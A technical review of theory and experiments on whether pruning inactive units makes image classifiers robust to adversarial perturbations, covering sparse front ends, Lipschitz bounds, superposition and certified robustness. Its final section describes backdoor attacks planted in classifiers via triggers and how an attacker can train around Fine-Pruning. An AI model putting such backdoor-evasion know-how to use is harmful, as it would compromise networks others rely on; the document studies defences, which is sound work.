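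The proof of the corollary also has a gap. It assumes that a classifier gives different labels to two images that are far apart in its features. Continuity guarantees only that sufficiently close images share a label, so distant ones may share one too. For example, a classifier that extracts an unnecessary feature b but gives it a weight of zero cannot be fooled by changes to b. Wang and colleagues' own trivial example of a strong-robust classifier is one that always gives the same answer, and it stays strong-robust however many features it extracts.

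Under a companion result, Corollary 5.2, a classifier is strong-robust if it shares the person's feature space, whichever norms the two use. This holds because, in a space with finitely many dimensions, a change that is small enough in one norm is also small in any other. But the change may have to be very small in the first norm, since the l1 norm of a perturbation to a CIFAR-10 image can be 3,072 times its l∞ norm. For example, the logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked uses the pixels themselves as features. If we also measure the person's sense of similarity by a norm on the pixels, as most papers on attacks do, this classifier is strong-robust under the corollary, even though FGSM fooled it almost every time.

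In theory, for almost every image, a continuous classifier is also either strong-robust or not robust at all. In the paper's measurements, accuracy falls more gradually as the perturbation budget grows. A VGG network classified 93.95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under FGSM, its accuracy was 78.07% at a budget of one brightness step out of 255, 37.67% at five steps and 20.92% at ten.

Nobody can check the assumption that the person's feature space is a proper subspace of the classifier's, because nobody has a list of the features that people use, and a real network probably lacks some of them. This matters less than it might seem, because Wang and colleagues separately consider a classifier that has unnecessary features and lacks some necessary ones, and conclude that it is neither strong-robust nor accurate.

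In this theory, a feature is unnecessary if people don't use it, whether or not clean images activate it. A unit that responds to a faint texture people ignore may be active on every photograph, while a dog detector is inactive on most photographs even though people use what it detects. The theory therefore gives a reason to remove inactive units only if they detect something that people ignore. Taken literally, Corollary 5.1 implies that removing 600 of 601 unnecessary features achieves nothing, since the remaining one is enough to prevent strong-robustness. Wang and colleagues suggest removing the features that change most under attack, which is the idea behind the defence DeepCloak.

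### Keeping only the coefficients that an image needs

Signal processing offers a stronger argument for removing what clean images don't use. An image of N pixels can be written as a weighted sum of N fixed patterns, such as wavelets, which are small waves at different positions and scales. For most natural images, only a few of the N weights, or coefficients, are large. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a "sparsifying front end" that calculates an incoming image's N coefficients, keeps the K largest, sets the rest to zero and passes the rebuilt image to the classifier.

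They analysed what this does to a linear classifier with weights w. Without the front end, an attacker can shift the score by up to ε‖w‖₁, as with a single unit. If the weights have an average absolute size of μ, that is about

εμN

The perturbation, like the image, is a sum of N patterns. When the weights are random, each pattern contributes about εμ to the shift on average. The front end deletes all but K of the patterns, so the remaining shift is about

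εμK

Keeping only K of an image's N coefficients reduces the attack's effect to roughly K/N of its original size. An MNIST digit has 784 coefficients, so keeping 2% of them leaves about 16 and reduces the effect to roughly a fiftieth.

That calculation applies to an attacker who knows the classifier but not the front end. An attacker who knows both will design the perturbation to fit the K patterns that survive. For this attacker, Marzi and colleagues prove a weaker bound, in which the shift grows no faster than K times some power of log N. The bound requires each pattern to be localised, or concentrated on a few pixels, so they expect wavelets to work better than the cosine waves of a discrete cosine transform, which extend over the whole image.

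Both results depend on the front end keeping the same K patterns before and after the attack. This is guaranteed if the smallest coefficient it keeps is more than 2ε times the largest l1 norm of any pattern. Otherwise, the attacker may be able to push a useful coefficient out of the top K and a harmful one in. The analysis also averages over classifiers whose weights are independent random numbers. Training may well concentrate the weights on the patterns that images contain. If so, the deleted patterns contributed less than a proportional share, and the gain is smaller than one would expect from K/N.

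In practice the gain was still large for a simple task. Marzi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, using pixel values from −1 to 1. An attack with ε = 0.25 cut its accuracy from 98.20% to 0%. After they added a front end that kept 2% of the coefficients and retrained the classifier, accuracy was 98.59% on clean digits, 97.31% against an attacker who didn't know about the front end, and 94.62% against one who did.

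Extending the argument to a ReLU network is harder. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues split the change in the output into two parts. The first is the change that the perturbation would cause with every unit's on-off switch fixed in its final position, which the linear analysis covers. The second comes from the switches that flip. They prove that few switches flip under certain assumptions. One very demanding assumption is that each unit's bias exceeds the largest shift an attacker could cause, by a margin that grows with N. Because they also scale each image to a length of 1, the image's contribution to the weighted input doesn't grow with N, so in a large network the bias alone would decide whether the unit is on.

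Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also tested a small convolutional network on all ten MNIST digits at ε = 0.2, with a front end that kept 3.5% of the coefficients. Under PGD with 100 random starts, accuracy was 61.04% with the front end and 5.12% without it. The front end lowered clean accuracy only from 99.31% to 98.97%. Under iterative FGSM, which starts from the clean image, the defended network's accuracy was 74.97%. They suggest that random starts help an attacker by flipping more switches, an effect that their linear analysis leaves out.

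This theory supports pruning inactive units less than it may appear to, although a coefficient close to zero on a clean image is the closest equivalent in the input to an inactive unit. The front end selects patterns separately for each image, whereas pruning deletes a unit for all of them. There is also less to gain inside a ReLU network. Any change to a zero coefficient shifts the score of a linear classifier, but an inactive ReLU unit already blocks many of the small changes that the front end would remove.

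### Sparse weights and linear models

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, combine a similar front end with certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within a given budget can change the label of a particular image. They start from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions, or components, in which a set of images varies most. Each component is a weighted sum of the pixels. Sparse PCA forces most of the weights to zero, and in their MNIST experiments about 5% remained nonzero.

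Write the components as the rows of a matrix W, and let a linear classifier with weights u and bias b decide between two classes, with y = +1 or −1 for the correct label. The margin of an image is m(x) = y(u · Wx + b). If

m(x) > ε‖Wᵀu‖₁

then no perturbation with an l∞ norm of at most ε can change the label. The list Wᵀu holds the overall weight of each pixel, so this is the rule for a single weighted sum again. For l2 perturbations, ‖Wᵀu‖₂ takes the place of ‖Wᵀu‖₁. The certified radius, which is the largest budget the guarantee covers, is the margin divided by the norm.

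Steunou and colleagues argue that sparse components make both norms smaller and so increase the radius. A single component of length 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels has an l1 norm of √784 = 28. If it is spread evenly over only 39 pixels, 5% of the total, the norm is about 6.2, so the maximum shift from an l∞ attack falls by a factor of 4.5.

Sparse PCA can lose its advantage when a classifier combines many components. A hundred components with 39 weights each have 3,900 weights in total, or about five for each pixel. If the positions and signs of these weights are unrelated across components, nearly every pixel gets some weight, and the l1 norm of Wᵀu is about as large as with dense components. The advantage remains only if the components together ignore many pixels, or if the classifier relies on just a few components.

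For l2 attacks, the argument fails even for one component. Ordinary PCA produces components that have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so ‖Wᵀu‖₂ equals ‖u‖₂. Under the paper's constraints, sparse components also have length 1 but need not be at right angles, so the largest possible ‖Wᵀu‖₂ for a given ‖u‖₂ is at least as large as with ordinary PCA and may be larger.

In the experiments, sparse PCA was more robust than PCA under both kinds of attack. With a small ReLU network on top of the components, FGSM at ε = 0.1 cut MNIST accuracy to below 80% with PCA, while accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. Sparse PCA was also more robust to l2 attacks when the task was to tell aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10. The theory doesn't explain the l2 result, which may be related to the margins or the network on top.

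The certificates depend on how many pixels a component uses, not on how often it is active. Ordinary PCA is closer to pruning inactive units, because it discards the directions in which clean images vary least. Steunou and colleagues cite a finding by Bhagoji and colleagues that discarding these directions forces an attacker to use larger perturbations. In the comparison with sparse PCA, however, both methods kept the same number of components, so the number discarded cannot explain the difference between them.

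The case for removing inactive inputs is clearest in a theorem about linear classifiers by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*. Take two equally common classes and a classifier that is equally accurate on both, with accuracy t. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average correctly classified images of the two classes. Theorem 3.1 bounds the accuracy r∞ under FGSM:

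r∞ ≤ (t/2) · w · (μ₊ − μ₋) / (ε‖w‖₁)

It also gives the average distance that a correctly classified image has to move, in Euclidean length, to reach the decision boundary (misclassified images count as zero):

r₂ = (t/2) · w · (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖w‖₂

The fraction in the first formula is an average over pixels, weighted by the size of each pixel's weight in the classifier. Each pixel contributes the difference between the two classes at that pixel, with a plus sign if the classifier's weight agrees with the direction of the difference and a minus sign if it doesn't. Removing a pixel with a below-average contribution raises the bound, at least as long as t and the average images stay the same. This is only an upper bound, so raising it doesn't guarantee higher robust accuracy. Guo and colleagues see no such link between sparsity and robustness in the second formula, because r₂ is greatest when w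 points in the same direction as μ₊ − μ₋, and removing weights usually won't bring w closer to that direction.

A dead pixel is a special case in which removal can only help. Some pixels near the edges of MNIST images are zero in every training image. The training gradient for a weight is proportional to the pixel it multiplies, so the data never change a dead pixel's weight, and it keeps its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. An attacker can raise the pixel by ε and shift the score through that weight. Deleting the weight doesn't change the score of any clean image, and it lowers the largest shift an attacker can cause. The weight is attack surface in the software engineer's sense because an attacker can reach it and the classifier doesn't need it. The same is true of a dead unit inside the network only if an allowed perturbation can switch it on.

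### A Lipschitz bound for ReLU networks

Guo and colleagues also have a theorem for ReLU networks, which people might take as support for pruning units. It uses the Lipschitz constant L, the largest rate at which the gap between two logits can change as the image moves within some region. If the correct logit exceeds another by G, no perturbation smaller than G/L in that region can close the gap. Anything that lowers L without lowering G therefore makes the image safer.

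Their Lemma 3.1 bounds L by a product with one factor for the final weights and two for each hidden layer j:

‖D_j‖ · ‖W_j‖

Here ‖W_j‖ is a norm of the layer's weights, and D_j is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The norm of D_j is 1 if at least one unit is on and 0 if none is, so switching off 511 units in a layer of 512 leaves this factor at 1.

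Theorem 3.3 then lets each weight in layer j be zero with probability α_j, independently of the others, and averages over the random choices:

E[L] ≤ c · (1 − η(α₁, …, α_{d−1}))

Because the function η increases with every α_j, Guo and colleagues conclude that sparser weights make L smaller. However, the constant c comes from the weights before pruning, so any improvement must come from η. In the proof sketch, η depends on the chance that the entire last hidden layer is off. When that happens, every image in the region gives the same logits, and the network cannot tell them apart. The theorem therefore guarantees more robustness only to the extent that pruning makes this failure more likely.

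The guaranteed improvement is also tiny. An input is silent if it is cut or comes from a unit that is off, and the sketch bounds the chance that a unit is off by the chance that all its inputs are silent. If a unit has 300 inputs, 90% of the weights are removed, and half of the previous layer is off, each input is silent with a probability of 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.95. The chance that all 300 are silent is then 0.95³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 million. The bound improves only if this happens to every unit in the layer at once.

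So Theorem 3.3 predicts nothing useful about deleting single units. Lemma 3.1 offers slightly more, because deleting a unit takes its weights out of ‖W_j‖. If we measure that norm by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, deleting one of 512 similar units lowers it by about 0.1%. But the reduction is the same whether the unit is active or not. If the unit is locally dead, the bound falls although no allowed perturbation has any more or less effect than before. A lower bound of this kind is therefore poor evidence that pruning has made a network harder to attack. (The experiments of Guo and colleagues, which prune individual weights, are a separate matter.)

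### Attackable features that the network needs

The theories so far allow that a network could lose its attackable parts and remain accurate. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these parts are what makes it accurate. For two classes with labels y = +1 and −1, they call a feature f useful if it agrees with the label on average:

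E[y · f(x)] > 0

They call it robustly useful if it still agrees on average when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation of each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful non-robust feature helps a classifier predict the correct label, but an attacker can easily erase or imitate it. It might be a faint pattern that occurs more often in photographs of cats than of dogs. People don't notice the pattern, but training a network only for accuracy favours using it.

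To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image so that a trained network would assign it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. A person looking at the new training set would see mostly wrong labels, such as dogs labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unmodified images with their true labels. It got 63.3% of them right, where guessing would get 10%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to recognise real members of the class.

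Ilyas and colleagues agree with Wang and colleagues that classifiers are vulnerable through features that people don't use, but they differ on how much removing those features would harm the classifier. If the features are useful, removing them lowers clean accuracy. To be useful, they must also be active on at least some clean images. A method that looks for units with little activity on clean images will therefore mostly miss the non-robust features, and those it does find will tend to matter for only a small share of images. The theory that these features are useful thus predicts that pruning inactive units has little effect on robust accuracy, because the features that attackers exploit are still there. This fits well with the activation measurements in which attacks mainly shift the units of the true and the predicted class.

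### Features that share units

Pruning units also assumes that an attack direction belongs to particular units. In a network with superposition, each feature is a direction that runs across several units, and because features outnumber units, the directions cannot all be at right angles. Activating one feature therefore slightly changes how strongly others appear to be present, which is called interference. Stevinson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* that attackers exploit this interference. In small synthetic models where they controlled the amount of superposition, they found that superposition was enough to create adversarial vulnerability and that the arrangement of the features predicted the attacks. They report similar patterns in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Interference is therefore one cause of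 adversarial examples, though not necessarily the main one in large networks.

A small example shows what deletion does in such a network. Let two units, whose outputs can be negative, store three features as directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If the next layer measures how far the activations point in direction A, raising feature B by 1 lowers that reading by 0.5. An attacker who can't easily erase A can therefore suppress it by adding a little of B and a little of C. Deleting unit 2 leaves this attack unchanged, because the reading for A still falls by 0.5 when B rises by 1. It also makes B and C indistinguishable to the network. Deleting unit 1 instead would remove the interference with A, but only by removing A altogether.

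On this account, a unit's average activity is a poor guide to what it contributes to an attack. Superposition is most useful to a network when features are rare, since rare features seldom interfere on clean images. A unit with low average activity may therefore hold parts of several rare features. If it is pruned, the network either loses those features or, after fine-tuning, represents them in the remaining units, which would increase interference. Pruning inactive units should therefore make a network no more robust, and possibly less so, unless those units carry no features.

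### Smooth fits and the number of parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a more general reason to keep a network large. Suppose that a model with p parameters fits n training examples, each a list of d numbers. They prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least

L ≳ √(nd/p)

Many models can fit n labels with about n parameters, but a smooth fit, with an L that stays small as the data grow, needs about nd. For MNIST, nd is 60,000 × 784, or about 47 million, though the realistic figure is lower because digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. The proof assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the model fits them more closely than it could without memorising the noise, and that the weights aren't enormous. It also assumes that the images come from a distribution with isoperimetry,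 a property that Gaussian distributions have and real photographs may have only roughly.

Removing parameters raises this lower limit on L, but slowly. Removing 10% of them raises it by about 5%, and removing 90% multiplies it by about 3.2. A network's L can also be far above the limit, so a pruned network may still be smoother than the original.

The law gives no reason to keep a unit that outputs zero on every possible input. The network computes the same function without it, so the law's limit for the smaller number of parameters already applied before pruning. A dormant unit, by contrast, can affect the function between and around the training images, where smoothness matters. Deleting it without changing the other weights could make the function smoother or rougher there, and the law can't be used to predict which. The law gives the clearest reason for caution about heavy pruning followed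 by fine-tuning, in which a much smaller set of parameters has to fit the same labels.

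## What removing an inactive unit does to the worst case

Deleting a unit that outputs zero on a clean image doesn't change that image's scores, but it can change the worst case. The worst case is the lowest score, relative to the other classes, that an attacker can force on the correct class within the perturbation budget. If no allowed perturbation can switch the unit on, the worst case stays the same. Otherwise, it may improve if the unit would have lowered the correct class's relative score, or worsen if the unit would have raised it. The example networks below are small enough to check by hand.

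### Units that an attacker cannot switch on

Take a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b. An attacker can raise its weighted input by at most ε‖w‖₁, so if

w · x + b + ε‖w‖₁ ≤ 0

the unit is locally dead around x. Deleting it changes no logit for any image within the budget, so the pruned network has exactly the same adversarial examples there and is exactly as robust.

This guarantee covers one image at a time. A unit is safe to delete for all images only if it outputs zero on every possible input, and such units may be rare. Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, searched for them in ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden units. Only 4% of the hidden units provably output zero on every input. Lahav and Katz then divided the input space into 32,768 boxes and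 analysed 50 of them in full. Within a box, an average of 70.2% of the hidden units were provably either always on or always off, and about four-fifths of those were always off.

Image classifiers have many locally dead units too. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) counted them at ε = 0.1 in two MNIST networks of identical design, each with 4,804 ReLUs when every position in a channel's map is counted separately. The adversarially trained network had, on average per image, 875 ReLUs that were provably off for every perturbation within the budget, 3,383 that were provably on, and 546 that might switch. The other network, trained to minimise a provable upper bound on its worst-case loss, had 3,130 that were provably off and only 121 that might switch.

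A dormant ReLU, meaning one that is off on the clean image but that an attacker can switch on, must be among those 546 or 121. So on a typical image, at most 11% of the ReLUs in one network and 2.5% in the other were dormant. The network with far more locally dead ReLUs was not clearly easier to fool. An attacker could make it misclassify exactly 4.38% of the test images, while the figure for the adversarially trained network was known only to be between 4.21% and 7.21%.

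### Units that an attacker can switch on

Consider an image with two pixels, x = (0.3, 0.1), and a budget of ε = 0.2 per pixel. The network computes

score = ReLU(x₁) − 3 · ReLU(x₂ − 0.2)

and its label is correct if the score is positive. On the clean image the second unit's weighted input is −0.1, so the unit is inactive and the score is 0.3. An attacker who lowers x₁ to 0.1 and raises x₂ to 0.3 brings the score down to 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and the label changes. Without the second unit the worst score is 0.1, which is still correct. Here pruning works just as its advocates hope.

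FGSM misses this attack because the second unit is off at the clean image, which makes the gradient with respect to x₂ zero. FGSM therefore changes only x₁ and stops at a score of 0.1. PGD also fails if it starts from the clean image. If it starts from a random point within 0.2 of each pixel's value, it has a one in four chance of starting with x₂ above 0.2, where the unit is on and the gradient points toward the attack. Anyone who tested both networks with FGSM would find them equally robust and miss a benefit of pruning.

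PGD can miss adversarial examples in trained networks as well, though not necessarily for this reason. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts. An exhaustive search within the same perturbation budget found a version that the network classified as a two.

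Deletion can also do harm. Take a single pixel, x₁ = 0.3, the same budget of 0.2, and the network

score = ReLU(x₁) + 3 · ReLU(0.2 − x₁) − 0.15

The second unit is again inactive on the clean image, and the score is 0.15. As the attacker lowers x₁, the score falls to 0.05 at x₁ = 0.2. Below that, the second unit switches on and adds three times what the first unit loses, so the score rises again. The worst score is 0.05, so the attacker cannot change the label. Without the second unit, the score keeps falling and reaches −0.05 at x₁ = 0.1, so deleting an inactive unit has created an adversarial example. An attacker who reused the original network's worst perturbation, x₁ = 0.2, would miss this example because the pruned network also scores 0.05 there.

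For a unit in the last hidden layer, it is easy to tell which of these can happen. Let h be the unit's activation, v_true its weight for the correct class and v_other its weight for some other class. The margin between the two logits is

m = m₀ + (v_true − v_other) · h

where m₀ is the margin without the unit. Since h is never negative, deleting the unit cannot reduce this margin if v_true is smaller than v_other, and cannot increase it if v_true is larger. In a classifier with two classes, the correct and the other class swap places from one image to the next. The same dormant unit therefore helps the attacker on images of one class and protects images of the other, and deleting it can only help the first group and only hurt the second. (In earlier layers the sign of a weight is not enough, because later layers can reverse its effect.)

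By the same formula, deleting a unit changes the worst-case margin by at most |v_true − v_other| · h_max, where h_max is the unit's largest activation under any allowed perturbation. So if two units have similar weights, one that fires on a tenth of the clean images but can never output more than 0.01 is safer to delete than one that is silent on all of them but can reach 5 under an allowed perturbation.

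### Proving that a deeper unit stays off

The first-layer test relies on knowing how far each pixel can move. For deeper units, one has to work out how far each activation in the previous layer can move, and a simple method for this is interval bound propagation. It gives each number entering a layer a midpoint μ and a radius r. The layer's weighted inputs then have midpoints and radii

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

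where |W| is the table of weights with the minus signs removed. A weighted input lies between μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. Applying ReLU to both ends gives the range of the activation, and the next layer repeats the calculation. At the first layer μ is the image and every radius is ε, so the upper end is w · x + b + ε‖w‖₁, as before. At any layer, a unit whose upper end is zero or less is locally dead. Gowal and colleagues put the cost at about that of running the network twice.

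In the first layer these ranges are exact if the pixels can vary independently. In later layers they are usually too wide, because the method ignores that units share inputs. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, give the example of an input z between 0 and 1 that feeds two units, z + 2 and 2 − z. The method finds ranges of 2 to 3 and 1 to 2, and so a range of 3 to 5 for their sum, although the sum is always 4. If a unit in the next layer subtracts 4.5 from this sum, its weighted input is always −0.5, so it is dead. But the calculated upper end is 0.5, so the method cannot prove that the unit is dead.

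Slower methods give tighter ranges. In the 100-neuron third layer of one of their MNIST networks, Xiao and colleagues found that simple intervals left an average of 70 neurons that might switch, a version that keeps track of shared inputs left 43, and an exact verifier left 32. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that an attacker can switch a unit on. Observing a unit stay inactive on many inputs doesn't prove that it is dead, because another input might activate it. Lahav and Katz therefore used 100,000 random inputs per box only to rule out candidates, then ran a formal verifier on the rest for up to four hours per query.

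### Why fine-tuning breaks the analysis

The analysis above assumes that the two networks differ only in the deleted unit. Fine-tuning changes the other weights. The attacker may then be able to activate units that were locally dead, the clean scores change, and the formula for the margin no longer describes the difference between the networks. Even if the deleted unit was dead on every possible input, the fine-tuned network can be more or less robust than the original.

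A robustness proof for one network can carry over to another if their outputs are close enough. A theorem in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) assumes that no logit differs by more than τ between the original and the pruned network anywhere within the budget. Since a margin is the difference between two logits, the worst margins then differ by at most 2τ. If the pruned network's worst margin is provably above 2τ, the original is also robust at that image, and the same holds with the two networks swapped. For a single deleted unit in the last hidden layer, τ is at most h_max times the unit's largest outgoing weight in absolute value. After fine-tuning, τ depends on every changed weight and may be too large to be useful. In that case, one has to attack or verify the new network from scratch.

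### More robust, or easier to prove robust

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the label. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. The two can be far apart. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reports an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 2/255. Its certified accuracy was approximately zero, because the verifier could not finish a proof for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image.

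The main obstacle to proving robustness is the number of *unstable* ReLUs, which are on for some allowed perturbations and off for others. An exact verifier may have to consider both possibilities for each one. In the worst case, U unstable ReLUs require searching at least 2ᵁ combinations, according to *Clip-and-Verify* (2025). A *stable* ReLU is always off (locally dead) or always on, so it needs no such split. Pruning that leaves fewer unstable ReLUs can therefore raise certified accuracy even if the network is no harder to fool.

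Pruning can improve a network's certified bound while making the network less robust. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, proves that pruning without further training never weakens a certified bound. The one-pixel network above is consistent with a result like this. For pixel values between 0 and 1, its score changes at a rate of at most 2 with the second unit and 1 without it. Dividing the clean score of 0.15 by these rates gives a guarantee that the label will hold for changes of up to 0.075 before deletion and 0.15 after. But a change of just over 0.15 alters the label after deletion, whereas no change to the pixel could do so before.

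Xiao and colleagues tested something close to removing inactive units. Their "ReLU pruning" replaces a ReLU with zero if fewer than 10% of the training images activate it. If fewer than 10% leave it inactive, they keep the unit but remove the on-off switch, so that it passes on its weighted input unchanged. They also trained networks with an extra penalty, RS Loss, which for a ReLU with lower and upper bounds l and u is

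−tanh(1 + l · u)

The product l · u is negative when the range includes both negative and positive values, so the penalty is high for unstable ReLUs and low for stable ones. All the networks in the table had adversarial training, with a penalty on large weights and removal of very small ones. The paper reports accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack and the share of images for which the verifier found no adversarial example, and the upper bound is the lower of these two figures.

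| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Upper bound on robust accuracy | Unstable ReLUs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1, before ReLU pruning | 98.99% | 89.13% | 94.93% | 503 |
| MNIST, after ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 91.58% | 94.45% | 278 |
| MNIST, ReLU pruning and RS Loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 94.38% | 101 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, ReLU pruning | 50.69% | 7.09% | 31.28% | 666 |
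| CIFAR-10, ReLU pruning and RS Loss | 40.45% | 20.27% | 22.74% | 54 |

ReLU pruning raised certified accuracy on MNIST by 2.45 points and cut the average solving time from 11.7 to 6.4 seconds. The upper bound on robust accuracy fell by half a point, so there is no sign that the network became harder to attack. With RS Loss, the two bounds almost meet, so the verifier reached a definite result for nearly every image. On CIFAR-10, RS Loss almost tripled certified accuracy, which Xiao and colleagues attribute mainly to faster proofs. The true robust accuracy may well have fallen, since it was at most 22.74% afterwards and could have been as high as 31.28% before.

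In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) conclude that it can, but their results mean different things for different training methods. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and pruned it over 16 rounds, resetting the remaining weights to their initial values and retraining after each round. They removed either the smallest weights or the channels with the smallest scaling factors, so neither method selected units by activity. The networks listed under "certified training" in the table were trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the loss, and the paper does not report their accuracy under attack.

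| Training | What remains | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | everything | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% |
| Adversarial | 3% of weights | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% |
| Adversarial | 35% of channels | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% |
| Certified | everything | 54.1% | – | 43.0% |
| Certified | 13% of weights | 61.0% | – | 50.1% |
| Certified | 21% of weights, with a stability penalty | 62.2% | – | 51.2% |
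| Certified | 79% of channels | 59.2% | – | 47.5% |

With adversarial training, pruning the network to 3% of its weights raised certified accuracy by 22 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 13. The verifier took an average of 279 seconds per image on the unpruned network, close to its limit of 300, so that network's certified accuracy of 1.5% mostly reflects unfinished proofs. Pruning probably made the network less robust and much easier to analyse. Li and colleagues found that the share of unstable neurons generally fell as they pruned more, but they point out that a network whose neurons are all stable is just a linear function.

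The gain under certified training is probably real. The unpruned network's robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy of 54.1%, so it would have to be robust on about 95% of the images it classifies correctly to match the best pruned network's 51.2%, which is unlikely. When Mao and colleagues used the same kind of certified training at this budget, certified accuracy was 57.11% and accuracy under attack was 57.28%, so nearly all robust images were certified.

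Still, most of the gain seems to come from better classification. When Li and colleagues kept 13% of the weights, certified accuracy rose by 7.1 points and clean accuracy by 6.9. They also chose the best pruned network using the same 200 test images they used for the comparison, which favours pruning. The baseline was weak too, since the unpruned network of Mao and colleagues, which had a somewhat different design and carefully tuned training, did better than any pruned network in the table. Better tuning may be able to produce the same gain as pruning did here.

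Removing a unit's on-off switch makes robustness easier to prove, even if the unit itself stays. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Linearity Grafting*, replace selected ReLUs with linear functions and treat ordinary neuron pruning as the special case in which that function is always zero. They report gains of over 30% in certified robustness on CIFAR-10 without certified training, and argue that fixing the function at zero may restrict the network more than necessary.

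## Removing units that clean images rarely activate

In its simplest form, the defence is to run clean images through a trained network, find the units that hardly respond, and delete them. It is best known for its use against backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a chosen pattern, the trigger. Researchers have tested it much less often against adversarial perturbations, and those results are harder to interpret.

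### Fine-Pruning

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a network. A dishonest company can return a network that is accurate on the customer's clean test data but makes errors whenever a specific trigger appears. Liu and colleagues reproduced three such attacks from earlier papers. A face recognition network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A speech network classified each spoken digit as the next one up if the recording contained a certain noise pattern. A traffic-sign detector mistook a sign with a Post-it note on it for another type of sign.

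A network that can learn such a behaviour without losing clean accuracy must have capacity to spare. Gu and colleagues had found that triggers activate units that are otherwise silent on clean inputs, and Liu and colleagues saw the same in the face and speech networks. If the trigger works through those units, deleting them should disable the backdoor at little cost. Their procedure has four steps:

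1. Run clean validation data through the network and record the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the channel with the lowest average and measure clean accuracy again.
3. Continue with the next lowest until clean accuracy falls below a set threshold.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

The defence prunes only the last convolutional layer because later layers encode features more sparsely, so deleting a channel there changes the network's behaviour more.

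Pruning first removes channels that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, and the network behaves as before. It then removes channels that the trigger activates but clean inputs do not, which disables the backdoor without reducing clean accuracy. Eventually it removes channels that clean inputs use, and clean accuracy drops. Because the defender doesn't know the trigger, they can't tell when the backdoor has gone and have to keep pruning until clean accuracy drops.

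Liu and colleagues first pruned without fine-tuning and stopped once clean accuracy dropped by more than 4%. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The rate fell sharply only after they deleted between 68% and 82% of the layer's channels. These layers evidently had much spare capacity, and deleting only a few of the least active channels would have left the backdoors working.

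### An attacker who expects pruning

An attacker who expects this defence can train the network so that the backdoor relies on channels that clean inputs also use. Pruning the idle channels then leaves the backdoor intact. Liu and colleagues built networks like this to test their own method. In the face network, about 84% of the channels in the last convolutional layer were inactive on both clean and triggered images, and pruning stopped the backdoor only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. In the speech network, reducing the backdoor's success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the original attack.

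The procedure ends with fine-tuning because pruning idle units can miss a backdoor that shares its units with clean inputs. Fine-tuning changes the weights that such a backdoor depends on and tends to erase it. Pruning is still needed because clean data can't change the weights of a unit it never activates, so fine-tuning alone can leave a backdoor in idle units untouched. In principle, the two steps together remove the backdoor in either case.

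The table gives the backdoor's success rate under each defence.

| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, original attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, attacker expects pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, original attack | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, attacker expects pruning | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, original attack | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
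| Traffic signs, attacker expects pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

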